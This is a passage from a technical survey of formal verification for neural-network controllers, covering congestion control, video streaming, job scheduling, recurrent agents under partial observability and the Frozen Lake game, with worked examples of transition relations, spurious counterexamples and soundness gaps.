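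*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest competition results, which cover the nine systems from CLIPPER's test and three others. In continuous time, CORA verified the unicycle in 8.0 seconds, cruise control in 3.2 and the pendulum in 4.1. It also verified attitude control and a quadrotor. Its results on both were inconclusive in the discrete-time reruns, which therefore understate what it can do on the original problems. Spacecraft docking remained unresolved because the computed set grew without limit, and CORA verified the cart-pole problem only after its developers had shrunk every side of the initial set to 40%. On the navigation problem, the policy mattered more than the tool. With the same plant, CORA took 412 seconds on a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds on one trained to account for sets of uncertain states.

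The pendulum results also differ between the continuous and Euler models. CORA proved that the continuous plant keeps its angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. CLIPPER's comparison, with the same initial set and physical constants, counts this property as false because a simulated run of the Euler plant left the safe range. The two TORA problems that ask the cart to reach a goal show the same pattern, but the time step may matter there in a different way, since a continuous trajectory can pass through the goal between two samples and a discrete-time check would miss it.

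Even a continuous-time proof can cover a slightly different system from the one specified. The benchmark policies update their output at fixed intervals (every 0.2 seconds for the unicycle), and the plant keeps following the old command in between. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax cannot represent this hold and instead models the policy as reacting continuously. Its proofs therefore leave out the effect of acting on an old reading, which for the unicycle may be up to 0.2 seconds old.

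## Congestion control and video streaming: encoding a window of past observations

A modeller can write down equations for the pendulum and the unicycle, but a computer sending data over the Internet has no such equations for the network between it and the receiver. It does not observe how many other senders share the links, and it detects congestion only from what happens to its own packets. Learned controllers for such systems therefore take as input a history window, a fixed number of recent measurements.

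whiRL, the verifier by Eliyahu and colleagues, uses this window as the state of the environment model. The transition relation then doesn't need a theory of the network. It only has to state how one window turns into the next.

### The shift constraint

Aurora is a learned congestion controller, a program that sets how fast to send packets. After each short interval, it records three numbers. The latency ratio is the current packet delay divided by the smallest delay so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived, so 1 means no loss and 2 means half the packets were lost. The latency gradient shows whether the delay is rising or falling. In Eliyahu and colleagues' version, the policy receives the last ten triples, 30 numbers in all. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

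Let $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(10)}$ be the triples in the window, oldest first. The next window $x'$ drops the oldest triple, moves the other nine up by one place and adds a new one:

$$x'^{(i)}=x^{(i+1)}\quad(i=1,\dots,9),\qquad x'^{(10)}\in M.$$

$M$ is the set of measurements allowed in the model, usually a range for each number. The new triple is a nondeterministic input. The shift is exact because the real program stores the window as a list in memory and updates it the same way.

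whiRL counts $k$ as the number of windows in the query. Without the shift constraint, the solver could choose all $30k$ numbers freely. Each of the $k-1$ transitions fixes 27 of them, which leaves $30+3(k-1)$. For $k=8$ that is 51 free numbers instead of 240. A shorter window reduces the count further. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, use an Aurora policy with a window of three triples, for which the count at $k=8$ would be 30.

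The constraint can also change the result of verification, as two of whiRL's Aurora properties show. Both concern windows in which at least half the packets were lost in every interval and the delay stayed near its minimum, but the policy does not lower its rate. The safety property forbids every such window, while the liveness property forbids only a loop of them, in which the policy would never slow down. whiRL found a single window with high and fluctuating losses that violates the safety property. It found no violation of the liveness property for any $k$ up to 8, and timed out after 24 hours for $k = 9$ and $k = 10$.

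Without the shift constraint, these two results could not occur together, because the solver could repeat the one violating window forever, and that would count as a loop. With the constraint, a window can follow itself only if all ten of its triples are equal, which rules out a window with fluctuating losses. The constraint therefore refines the model by removing spurious loops without excluding any real behaviour.

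The search for loops also has a gap, because a loop of $n$ windows forces the measurements to repeat exactly every $n$ steps, which real measurements hardly ever do. The liveness result therefore does not exclude a run in which the losses keep varying and the policy never slows down, and Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounded search cannot detect such runs. Proving that no two consecutive windows can both be of the forbidden kind would exclude them, since any endless run of such windows contains a consecutive pair. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which adds k-induction to whiRL, lists all four of its Aurora properties as settled with $k$ no larger than 2.

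### How the action affects the next window

Eliyahu and colleagues write that the policy's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry of the next window, but the inputs they list are two ratios and a gradient, with no sending rate. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the same three inputs and adds the policy's output to the state, but describes the new measurements only as "associated with" the change in rate. As described in these papers, no constraint links the action to the next observation, so the solver may choose the same three measurements whether the policy doubles its rate or halves it.

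This makes the model an over-approximation, since it always permits the real network's response. An UNSAT answer holds for any link capacity and any competing traffic, as long as the measurements stay within $M$. The model cannot support a proof that relies on the policy's effect on the network, such as "the queue drains after the sender slows down". Aurora's properties don't rely on that effect, because they concern only how the policy responds to certain histories.

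Leaving out the rate also changes what counts as a loop. With $k$ at only 2, whiRL found that the policy can keep lowering its rate even though conditions are excellent. Here the window repeats while the rate falls to its minimum. This is physically plausible, because sending less over an idle link leaves delay and loss unchanged. The model would also accept a loop in which the policy kept raising its rate while the delay stayed at its minimum, but a real link would eventually fill up.

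A modeller could add the rate to the state. Zangooei and colleagues give Aurora's update rule: an action $a\ge 0$ multiplies the rate by $1+\alpha a$, and a negative action divides it by $1-\alpha a$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Multiplying two unknowns is not linear, but taking logarithms turns the rule into

$$\log r'=\log r+\varphi(a),\qquad \varphi(a)=\begin{cases}\log(1+\alpha a)&a\ge 0\\-\log(1-\alpha a)&a<0.\end{cases}$$

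The function $\varphi$ has a single input, so the chords and tangents from the previous section can enclose it. Describing how the link responds to the rate is harder.

### Histories that no network could produce

The three numbers in a triple are related. If the delay keeps rising, the latency ratio must rise too, but the model lets the solver choose the two independently.

In whiRL's queries about excellent conditions, every gradient lies between $-0.01$ and 0.01 and every latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. Suppose the gradient is measured in seconds of delay per second, each interval lasts as long as the minimum delay, and the delay changes gradually. A constant gradient of 0.01 then adds 1% of the minimum delay in each interval, so the ratio rises by about 0.09 between the first interval and the tenth. The solver can still set all ten gradients to 0.01 and all ten ratios to 1.00, a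 history that no such connection could produce.

Such histories can make a counterexample spurious. A modeller could exclude them by adding a constraint such as $|r'-r-g'|\le e$, where $r$ and $r'$ are now successive latency ratios, $g'$ is the new gradient and $e$ is a tolerance. The tolerance would have to be large enough to cover intervals of varying length, sudden jumps in delay and updates to the minimum, or the constraint would exclude real histories.

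Testing the counterexample is often easier than tightening the model. For the loop in which Aurora keeps slowing down, one can set every gradient to 0 and both ratios to 1 throughout the window. An idle link can produce this history, and a single evaluation of the neural network shows whether the policy still lowers its rate. If it does, the problem doesn't depend on an impossible combination of delays. Otherwise, the loop might still be real at slightly different values.

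Zangooei and colleagues also leave histories unconstrained. If a counterexample seems uncommon, they suggest narrowing the input ranges to rule it out. This is a refinement only if the excluded histories are impossible. If they are just rare, narrowing the ranges adds the assumption that they never occur, and the proof doesn't apply when one does.

### Stacked image frames

Policies that act on images often receive a history window too, because a single image shows where things are but not how they are moving. Policies that play video games commonly take the last four frames as input, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The same shift constraint applies, since at each step three frames move up one place and one new frame enters. One stack has 28,224 pixels and each further step adds 7,056, so a query with $k=8$ has 77,616 free numbers, compared with 225,792 without the constraint.

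The model must shift the window in the same way the program fills the stack. If the policy acts on every second frame and the stack holds four consecutive frames, two new frames enter per decision, so the window moves by two places. A model that moved it by one would exclude the real transitions. The initial set must also include the stacks that occur at the start of an episode, when a program may fill the empty places with blank frames or copies of the first frame.

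Letting the solver choose the new entry freely works much less well for images. Each of the three network measurements has a plausible range, and most combinations within those ranges are at least close to something that can happen. But almost all combinations of 7,056 pixels are noise that no screen or camera would ever show, and the solver will readily return them as counterexamples. Useful proofs about policies that take images as input therefore need a model that connects each new frame to the state of the scene.

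### Pensieve: a proof for one download time

Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video. A video player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and stores them in a buffer until it plays them. Before each download, Pensieve picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the buffer runs empty. The policy receives the last bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left, the next chunk's size at each bitrate, and the histories of download times and throughputs.

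whiRL shifts both histories, reduces the number of remaining chunks by one, and sets the last bitrate in the new window to the one the policy has just chosen. In contrast to Aurora, the action therefore does shape the next observation.

The new entries in the two histories, throughput $c$ and download time $d$, are difficult to encode because they must satisfy $c\,d=s$, where $s$ is the amount of data downloaded. If both $c$ and $d$ are unknown, this is a product of two variables, which the solver behind whiRL does not accept. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the product by fixing one of the two. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* fixes the download time at one value per query and repeats the query for values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1.

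Fixing $d$ at 5 seconds makes the relation linear, $c=s/5$. But the model then contains only runs in which every chunk takes 5 seconds, so an UNSAT answer applies only to those runs. The full series of 111 queries covers 111 connections, each with a constant time per chunk. It leaves out a connection on which every chunk takes 5.05 seconds, and one on which the first chunk takes 5 seconds and the next takes 9. Covering every sequence of eight grid values would need $111^8$ queries, about $2\times10^{16}$, and would still miss values between the grid points.

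Leaving $c$ and $d$ unconnected would restore soundness, but the solver could then combine slow downloads with high throughput. An enclosure avoids both problems. For $d$ between 4 and 5, a tangent and a chord give

$$0.4444-0.0494\,d\;\le\;\tfrac1d\;\le\;0.45-0.05\,d,$$

with the tangent's coefficients rounded. Neither line is off by more than about 1.3%. Eleven pieces of this width cover the range from 4 to 15 seconds. Since the policy picks one of six bitrates, $s$ takes one of six known values if the chunk size depends only on the bitrate, and within each case $s\cdot\frac1d$ has linear bounds. One query could then cover every mixture of download times in the range, at the price of more case splits.

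The buffer raises a separate question. If the player measures it whenever a chunk arrives, and ignoring any upper limit, the level in seconds follows

$$b'=\max(b-d,\,0)+4.$$

This equation is piecewise linear, so a solver could handle it exactly, but the transition relation that Eliyahu and colleagues list does not include it. The omission makes no difference for their property about slow networks, because the query holds the buffer at 4 seconds and the equation also gives exactly 4 when every download takes longer than 4 seconds. whiRL found no violation of this property for any $k$ from 2 to 8.

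Omitting the buffer equation may matter for the property about fast networks. For every video length tested, whiRL found cases in which Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate throughout, although each chunk downloaded in less time than it takes to play. If each 4-second chunk downloads in 1 second, the buffer should grow from 4 seconds to 7, 10 and 13. Without the equation, the solver may keep the buffer at 4 seconds, where a low bitrate is easier to justify. Each counterexample therefore needs to be checked against the equation before it is treated as a fault in the policy.

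The link between throughput and download time also affects properties that compare two inputs. Zangooei and colleagues check whether Pensieve ever responds to a higher throughput by lowering the bitrate by more than three levels. Their query raises the measured throughput slightly but keeps all other inputs the same, including download time. For a chunk of a given size, however, a higher throughput means a shorter download, so both inputs should change. A counterexample may therefore involve an input that cannot occur, and an UNSAT answer does not cover the realistic case in which download time falls as throughput rises. The query instead tests how sensitive the policy is to an error in one of the two measurements.

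The results also show how quickly queries get harder as the input ranges widen. The solvers settled most queries when each input was restricted to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more timed out at the full range. Restricting each of Pensieve's inputs to the middle 60% leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the input space by volume, and it excludes values at the edge of a range, such as an almost empty buffer.

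### DeepRM: jobs that never arrive

The third system that Eliyahu and colleagues verified, DeepRM, assigns computing jobs to the processors and memory of a cluster. Its policy takes as input which resources are in use, a short queue of jobs and the number of further jobs in a backlog. It either starts a job from the queue or waits. In Eliyahu and colleagues' transition relation, both actions update the resources, but only starting a job changes the queue, by removing that job.

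Read literally, this excludes new arrivals during a wait. That is correct when the queue is full, because a new job can only join the backlog. But if the queue has an empty place, a job may fill it in the real system but not in the model.

This problem does not affect the published verdicts. whiRL found violations of three properties at $k=1$, where the query contains no transition. It also proved the remaining property, which concerns a single decision, within seconds. If the query allows every state as a starting state, an UNSAT answer at $k=1$ means that no bad state exists, so the answer is UNSAT for every $k$, whatever the transition relation permits.

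A proof over two or more steps could be unsound if the model leaves out new arrivals. Suppose the queue holds one large job that does not fit, and the property is that the policy never waits while half the resources are free and small jobs are in the queue. In the model, no small job appears while the policy waits, so the query is UNSAT even for a policy that would ignore every small job. In the real cluster, five small jobs may arrive during the first wait, and the policy may then wait again. To allow for this, the modeller can let each empty place either stay empty or receive any permitted job, and let the backlog grow. This encoding needs one two-way choice per place and a nondeterministic input for the new job's size and duration.

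### CCAC: a model of the path itself

The window models above leave out the network and let the solver choose what the sender measures. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) presents CCAC, a tool that instead models the path between sender and receiver. The solver chooses how the path delays and delivers packets, and the sender's measurements follow from those choices.

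A simplified model shows how nondeterministic delay and service can be written with piecewise-linear constraints. Let $A_t$ be the number of packets sent up to step $t$, and let $C$ be the number that the link can carry per step. A perfectly regular link would have delivered

$$S^*_t=\min(A_t,\;S^*_{t-1}+C).$$

Real paths are less regular, so the model lets the path hold back any packet for up to $D$ steps. The number actually delivered, $S_t$, then has to satisfy

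$$S^*_{t-D}\le S_t\le S^*_t,\qquad S_t\ge S_{t-1}.$$

The capacity $C$ can also be an unknown that the solver picks once for the whole run. If $C=10$, $D=2$ and the sender sends 10 packets per step, the solver may deliver nothing for two steps and 30 packets in the third. Although the link runs at a constant speed, a controller that estimates capacity from the latest burst would triple its rate, while one that treats a lack of deliveries as congestion would cut it.

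Such bursts occur in practice. Arun writes that CCAC's network model includes ACK aggregation, in which confirmations of receipt arrive in batches, and irregular delays from operating systems and wireless links. He also reports that the tool found previously unknown performance problems in two established algorithms, AIMD (which raises its rate steadily and cuts it sharply after a loss) and the widely used BBR. *Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues, 2024) reports that CCAC also found cases in which Copa, another hand-written algorithm, uses an arbitrarily small share of the link.

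A path model connects the action to the next observation, because the rate determines $A_t$, which limits what the path can deliver. It also connects the measurements to each other. A packet's delay is the time between $A$ reaching the packet's number and $S$ reaching it, so the latency ratio and the gradient both come from the same two curves. The model can then support claims about the traffic itself, such as that the link stays at least half full. However, these claims depend on the path model, and the proof does not cover a real path that delays packets for longer than $D$.

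### Joining a path model to a learned controller

CCAC's published cases are hand-written algorithms, which Arun and colleagues encode for Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas. A learned controller such as Aurora would bring back several nonlinear relations. Its sending ratio divides packets sent by packets delivered, both unknowns in a path model, and its rate update multiplies two unknowns. Each relation would need an enclosure, in addition to the copies of the network. The ten triples in the first window describe a time before the query begins. The modeller can leave them free, which is sound but loose, or generate them by running the path model for ten extra intervals.

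Recent work on learned congestion control has mostly examined the policy's own response. *Canopy* (2024) builds verification into the training of Orca, a learned controller that sets the congestion window, the number of unacknowledged packets allowed in transit. It bounds the congestion windows that the policy can choose over a range of inputs, and the trained policy comes with a certificate for large parts of the input space. Zangooei and colleagues also check one decision at a time. They point out that a property proved for every input in a range holds regardless of the trajectory that led to that input.

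That is correct, and it amounts to a transition relation that permits every next window within the range. Such a proof can show that a controller never speeds up when losses rise, but not that the link stays busy or that a queue eventually drains, because these depend on how the path responds to a series of decisions. Proving claims of that kind requires putting the path model and the copies of the policy in the same query, and neither *Canopy* nor the tool of Zangooei and colleagues builds such a query.

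## Agents with recurrent memory that see only part of the state

A recurrent neural network keeps a *memory*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the old memory and the new observation. Anything it has observed since the start of a run can therefore influence its next action, whereas a history window keeps only the last few observations. Engineers use recurrent networks under partial observability, when the observation does not reveal the whole state, for instance because a sensor measures position but not speed.

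Besides the state of the world $x_t$ and the observation $o_t$, a query about such a policy needs the memory $h_t$ at each step. Three constraints link them:

$$o_t\in O(x_t),\qquad (u_t,h_{t+1})=r(o_t,h_t),\qquad x_{t+1}\in\tau(x_t,u_t).$$

Here $r$ is the network, and $O(x)$ and $\tau(x,u)$ are the sets of observations and next states that the model permits.

### Two places that look alike

Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with two places, 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Place 1 has a wall to its left, and place 2 has a staircase to its right. Moving left takes the robot from 2 to 1, or leaves it at 1. Moving right takes it from 1 to 2, or from 2 down the stairs, which is the bad state. The robot may start at either place. Its sensor always reports $o=1$, whichever place it is in.

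A deterministic policy without memory would repeat one action forever, so it could not patrol. One number of memory is enough:

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(o_t-h_t),\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}\text{left}&h_{t+1}>0.5\\ \text{right}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the memory starts at 0, it then alternates between 1 and 0, and the robot moves left, right, left, right. The first move takes the robot to place 1 from either starting place, so it never falls.

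A modeller might leave the location out of the state, since the policy never receives it, and let the solver choose any location that fits the observation at each step. This is sound because the robot's real sequence of locations is among the choices, but it can produce spurious counterexamples. When the robot moves right at the second step, the solver can put it at place 2 and send it down the stairs, although the real robot is always at place 1 then.

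Guessing a single starting location causes the opposite error. If a policy alternates in the other order, right first, and the modeller assumes a start at place 1, the robot goes to 2, back to 1 and so on, so the query is UNSAT. But a real robot that starts at place 2 falls at its first step.

In the correct model, the solver chooses the location once, at the start, and the transition relation determines it from then on. The resulting query is UNSAT for the left-first policy and SAT for the right-first one.

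### Unrolling the network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, presented what they believed to be the first method for verifying agents of this kind. They convert the recurrent network into an ordinary feedforward one, in which information flows only from each layer to the next, so that existing solvers can handle it. For three observations, the corridor network becomes

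$$h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(o_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(o_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(o_0-h_0))).$$

Each step of the run is now a layer. The second and third observations must be held until the computation reaches their layers, and Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this. In "input on start", the first layer multiplies all observations by the network's input weights, and extra units carry the results forward to the layers that use them. In "input on demand", the extra units carry the raw observations, and each layer multiplies its own observation by the input weights.

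The difference affects the size of the query. If each observation has two numbers and the memory has 16 units, a waiting observation takes up 16 units in every layer it passes through under the first scheme and two under the second. Over eight observations, the first scheme uses a total of 448 units to carry waiting observations, and the second uses 56.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions give the same output as the original network for every input sequence of the chosen length. The proof shows, layer by layer, that layer $k$ holds the memory after $k$ observations, and it relies on the waiting values passing through unchanged. A ReLU would turn a negative speed into zero, so the carrying units must either skip the ReLU or carry the positive and negative parts of each value separately. The formal definitions list only the weights and mention neither option, so anyone reimplementing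 the method would need to add one.

The test case was a pendulum that starts upright or leaning slightly to one side. A policy with 16 memory units pushes it with a force of $-1$ or 1, and must not let it lean more than a given angle to the other side after $n$ steps. For $n=8$, the solver took 240 to 693 seconds with input on start and about 0.7 seconds with input on demand. Input on start was slightly faster in a few of the shortest queries. In one counterexample, for $n=3$ and a limit of $\pi/70$ (about 0.045 radians), the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the policy pushes it the same way three times, and it ends at $-0.046$ radians.

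These results show how the encodings scale, but they provide little evidence about a real pendulum, because the environment model is a second neural network fitted to the dynamics, and the query includes no bound on its error. They also do not test partial observability, since the policy receives both the angle and the angular velocity, which together are the whole state.

Unrolling also repeats work, because it computes the action at each step with a separate network that starts again from the first observation. A query over eight steps therefore contains networks of length one to eight, with 36 recurrent layers in total. With input on demand, the number of variables grew from 273 for one step to 4,970 for eight. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) describes unrolling as usable only for small networks and few time steps. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification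 of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio later encoded the recurrent network directly. If the memory is a variable in the query, each step can reuse the memory from the previous step, so eight steps need only eight copies of the layer.

### Several agents, each with its own memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this encoding to several agents, each with its own observation of the shared world, its own network and its own memory. The transition relation takes all agents' actions together and returns a set of possible next states, so it can include wind or other disturbances as nondeterministic inputs. But the observation is a function of the state, so a modeller who wants sensor noise has to add it to the state as an extra variable.

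To solve a query, their tool first computes a range for every state and memory variable after each step. This is fast but, like the boxes around the pendulum's reachable sets, it loses the dependencies between variables. Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the memory

$$z'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-(x_1+x_2)+z\big),$$

which starts at 0. The first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so the computed upper bound on $z$ grows by 1 at every step. In fact the first term is never larger than the second, and $z$ stays at 0 forever. A mixed-integer program that contains the equations of all steps finds this. The tool therefore turns to such a program when the ranges are too loose, and uses the ranges to settle in advance which ReLUs are always active or always inactive.

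The benchmark for this combination was a lunar lander in wind. Its policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units and receives the position, the angle and whether each leg touches the ground, but no velocities. The query asks whether the lander's tilt is below a limit after exactly $t$ steps. For a limit of $\pi/30$, the times in seconds were:

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with ranges first |
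|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues report an improvement over the direct encoding of about an order of magnitude for the longer runs, but their table shows a factor of 3.5 to 4 at ten steps. The factor is far larger at one or two steps, where the ranges alone are enough to answer the query.

In a second benchmark, two or four agents must reach landmarks, and verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The benchmark environments use piecewise-linear approximations of sine and cosine. The paper does not claim that these enclose the true functions, so an UNSAT answer applies only to the approximated environment.

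### Claims about runs without end

Hosseini and colleagues also verify claims in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the pole always stays up" or "the agent eventually reaches its target". For a fixed number of steps, their method can in principle decide every such claim. No method can do this when the number of steps is unlimited, so searches for an answer succeed only sometimes. An appendix to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* derives this impossibility from the fact that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program.

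A lasso search, like whiRL's search for loops, can refute a claim that something eventually happens by finding a run that avoids the event and returns to an earlier environment state with the same memory. If the memory differed, the policy might act differently the second time. In the corridor, the robot is at place 1 with memory 1 after its first step and again after its third, so it can go back and forth forever without reaching a third place.

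The paper's text defines a lasso as a single trajectory that visits the same state twice, but the published pseudocode tests the weaker condition that the set of states reachable at one step overlaps the set reachable at another. Suppose $x$ starts at 0 or 1 and grows by 1 at each step. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the pseudocode would report a run that never reaches 10, although every run does. A correct query must require a single trajectory to repeat a state. Even then, the lasso may be spurious if the model is an over-approximation.

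To prove that something always holds, the tool searches for an inductive invariant, a set of pairs of world state and memory that contains every starting pair and that no step can leave. In the corridor, three pairs are enough: place 1 with memory 0, place 2 with memory 0, and place 1 with memory 1. Every step from these pairs leads to one of the three, and none of them is at the bottom of the stairs. The set leaves out place 2 with memory 1, from which the robot would fall. An invariant about locations alone would have to include place 2 without specifying the memory, so it could not exclude the dangerous pair while keeping the safe one.

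The tool searches for invariants in two ways. It can start from the initial pairs and add their successors until no new pairs appear, which produces the three pairs above. It can also start from all pairs and apply the transition relation repeatedly until only acceptable pairs remain. The second search fails in the corridor because a robot at the bottom of the stairs stays there.

In one benchmark, a cart balances a pole, and the policy receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The tool proved the property for a policy with two layers of 16 units in 5 to 12 seconds, for angle limits from $\pi/40$ to $\pi/10$. It refuted the property for a policy with one layer of 16 units in under 3 seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, it found an invariant for the tightest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two of the wider limits, although a proof for the tightest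 limit also covers the wider ones. The printed formula bounds the angle on only one side, so it does not rule out the pole falling to the other side.

Proving that a pendulum eventually swings upright took longer. The tool needed 32 to 183 seconds with one layer of 10 units, and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds with one layer of 20. With two layers of 10, it timed out on three of the four queries.

### Extracting a controller that is small enough to check

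In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) derive a finite-state controller from the network, so the query does not have to include the network itself. The controller is a table with a fixed number of memory nodes. For each node and observation, it gives the next node and the probability of each action.

To obtain the table, they insert a small extra network that compresses the memory into $B$ numbers and rounds each to $-1$, 0 or 1, which allows at most $3^B$ nodes. They then simulate the modified network in its environment and record every transition from one node to the next. The environment has finitely many states and known probabilities, so combining it with the controller gives a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. A standard tool, PRISM, computes the probability that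 the chain satisfies the specification.

Carr and colleagues give an example that resembles the corridor. Three states look the same to the agent, which has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node that always moves up succeeds with probability one third, while a controller with two memory nodes that alternates between up and down meets the requirement. When a controller fails, they look at its decisions in the critical states. If the action probabilities there are close to uniform, they retrain the network on new data from those states. Otherwise they allow more memory nodes.

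This method handles much larger worlds than direct solvers do. In a navigation task with 160,000 states, the extracted controller had nine memory nodes and a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. The whole procedure took about 8,200 seconds, whereas PRISM's solver for partially observable problems ran out of memory at 625 states.

However, the verdict applies to the extracted controller, not the network. Extraction preserves the format of observations and actions, and the transitions that occurred in simulation, after rounding. It loses any difference between memories that round to the same node, and any behaviour that no simulated run triggered. If a network behaved well for 1,000 steps and then wrongly moved right twice in a row, a controller built from 100-step runs would not contain the mistake.

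The proof applies to the deployed system if the engineer deploys the extracted controller, as Carr and colleagues propose. If the engineer deploys the original network, the proof is about a plain approximation of the policy, even if the environment model is exact. Later versions keep this structure. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, again train a recurrent policy and then extract a controller from it automatically. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build controllers whose decisions match the network's "as closely as possible", but again only on sampled trajectories.

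### Which memories the query must allow at the start

A query has to allow every memory that the deployed program can hold at the query's step 0. If the program sets its memory to zero before each run and the query begins at the start of a run, zero is the only value needed. Akintunde and colleagues build this value into their definition of the network, while Hosseini and colleagues let the modeller specify a set of initial memories.

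In the corridor, the query with $h_0=0$ is UNSAT for any number of steps. Suppose the program does not reset its memory between patrols. The robot stops at place 1 with memory 1, and somebody carries it to place 2. When it starts again, the new memory is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1)=0$, so it moves right and falls down the stairs. The proof does not apply to this run because the run starts with $h_0=1$, which is outside the initial set.

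A restart in the middle of a run sets the memory to zero whatever state the machine is in, so the initial set has to combine zero memory with every state in which a restart can happen. A proof that covers only the usual starting position leaves these runs out.

Allowing every memory value is sound but produces spurious counterexamples. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect for agents that have to avoid obstacles on a grid. On a 4-by-4 grid, 23.87% of memories drawn at random from the whole range led to a wrong action, compared with 1.44% of memories that the agent can actually have at the position being checked. On an 8-by-8 grid, the shares were about 21% and 13%, so most of the apparent failures remained.

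Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to separate possible memories from impossible ones on larger grids, using pairs of state and memory recorded while the policy was learning. The result is a statistical estimate of how often the policy fails. A proof could not use the classifier as a constraint, because the classifier might reject a memory that occurs in operation but did not occur in training.

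Hosseini and colleagues define the initial set by listing the states and the memories separately and allowing every combination, which can include pairs that never occur together. For a query that begins in the middle of a patrol, the possible memories are 0 and 1 and the possible places are 1 and 2, so the combinations include place 2 with memory 1, and the solver returns a fall that cannot happen. The modeller can add a constraint that links memory to state, provided it holds in every real run, or start the query earlier, when the memory is known. It is often easier to change the program so that it resets the memory at a defined moment. The query can then start at that moment with a single memory value and every state the world may be in.

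## Frozen Lake: chance as free choice and chance as probability

Frozen Lake is a small game for testing reinforcement learning. A robot has to cross a grid of ice tiles to a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the robot may slide to the left or right of its intended direction, but never backwards. A move that would take the robot off the grid leaves it where it is.

A modeller can treat the slip as a nondeterministic input and let the solver pick it, or give each outcome a probability. Free choice shows whether any sequence of slips leads to a hole, while probabilities show how often that happens. The following grid is small enough to work out both by hand:

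| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (hole) |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 (hole) | 8 | 9 (goal) |

### Letting the solver pick the slip

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) verify a trained policy on this grid in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. They encode the problem as a mixed-integer program, so the transition relation must be piecewise linear and allow at most a fixed number $b$ of next states for each state and action ($b = 3$ on the lake).

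Since the robot can slide in any direction except backwards, the only safe action next to a hole is to move directly away from it. On tile 4, directly above the hole on 7, the robot has to go up. A careful policy goes down on tile 1, left on 2, up on 4, right on 5, down on 6 and right on 8, and no sequence of slips takes the robot into a hole. A hasty policy differs only on tile 4, where it goes right, towards the goal. The solver then finds a run in which the robot moves from 1 to 4 and slips down to 7, so the two-step query is SAT and the verdict is "unsafe".

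The trained policy, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, avoided the holes for every horizon from 1 to 10 steps. It failed the stronger requirement of also being on the goal after $k$ steps. No policy can meet that requirement here, because every action on tile 1 can end against the edge of the grid, so the solver can keep the robot there forever.

### Why the number of steps has a limit

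As with recurrent agents, no algorithm can decide every claim about runs of unlimited length, even when the policy has no memory. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the environment's state. Two real numbers store the symbols on the tape to the left and right of the machine's head, one symbol per decimal digit. Multiplying or dividing by ten moves the head, and a few ReLU units read the leading digit. An algorithm that could decide whether the system ever reaches a given set of states could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. The environment in this proof is deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from chance.

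They therefore limit the number of steps and use a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), which can combine claims about every run with claims about some run, such as "whatever happens in the next two steps, the robot can still reach the goal in three more". Like any claim that some run exists, this one carries over to the real lake only if the model permits nothing the real lake cannot do.

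To check a claim, their tool encodes the claim's negation as a mixed-integer program and looks for a solution. Where the negation requires some next state to have a certain property, the program contains $b$ binary variables, one for each outcome, and the variable that equals 1 switches on the constraints for its outcome. Where the negation requires every next state to have the property, the program contains $b$ copies of everything that follows.

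A safety claim fails if one bad run exists, so the program for its negation needs only the 0-or-1 choices and grows in proportion to $k\cdot b$. If the negation contains "every" at each step, the program grows in proportion to $k\cdot b^k$. For ten steps on the lake, the first case involves 30 possible moves and the second involves 59,049 possible runs. Checking bounded safety is coNP-complete, the same complexity class as proving a property of a single network. Checking arbitrary bounded CTL claims is PSpace-hard and lies in coNExpTime, a class that allows for exponentially large programs.

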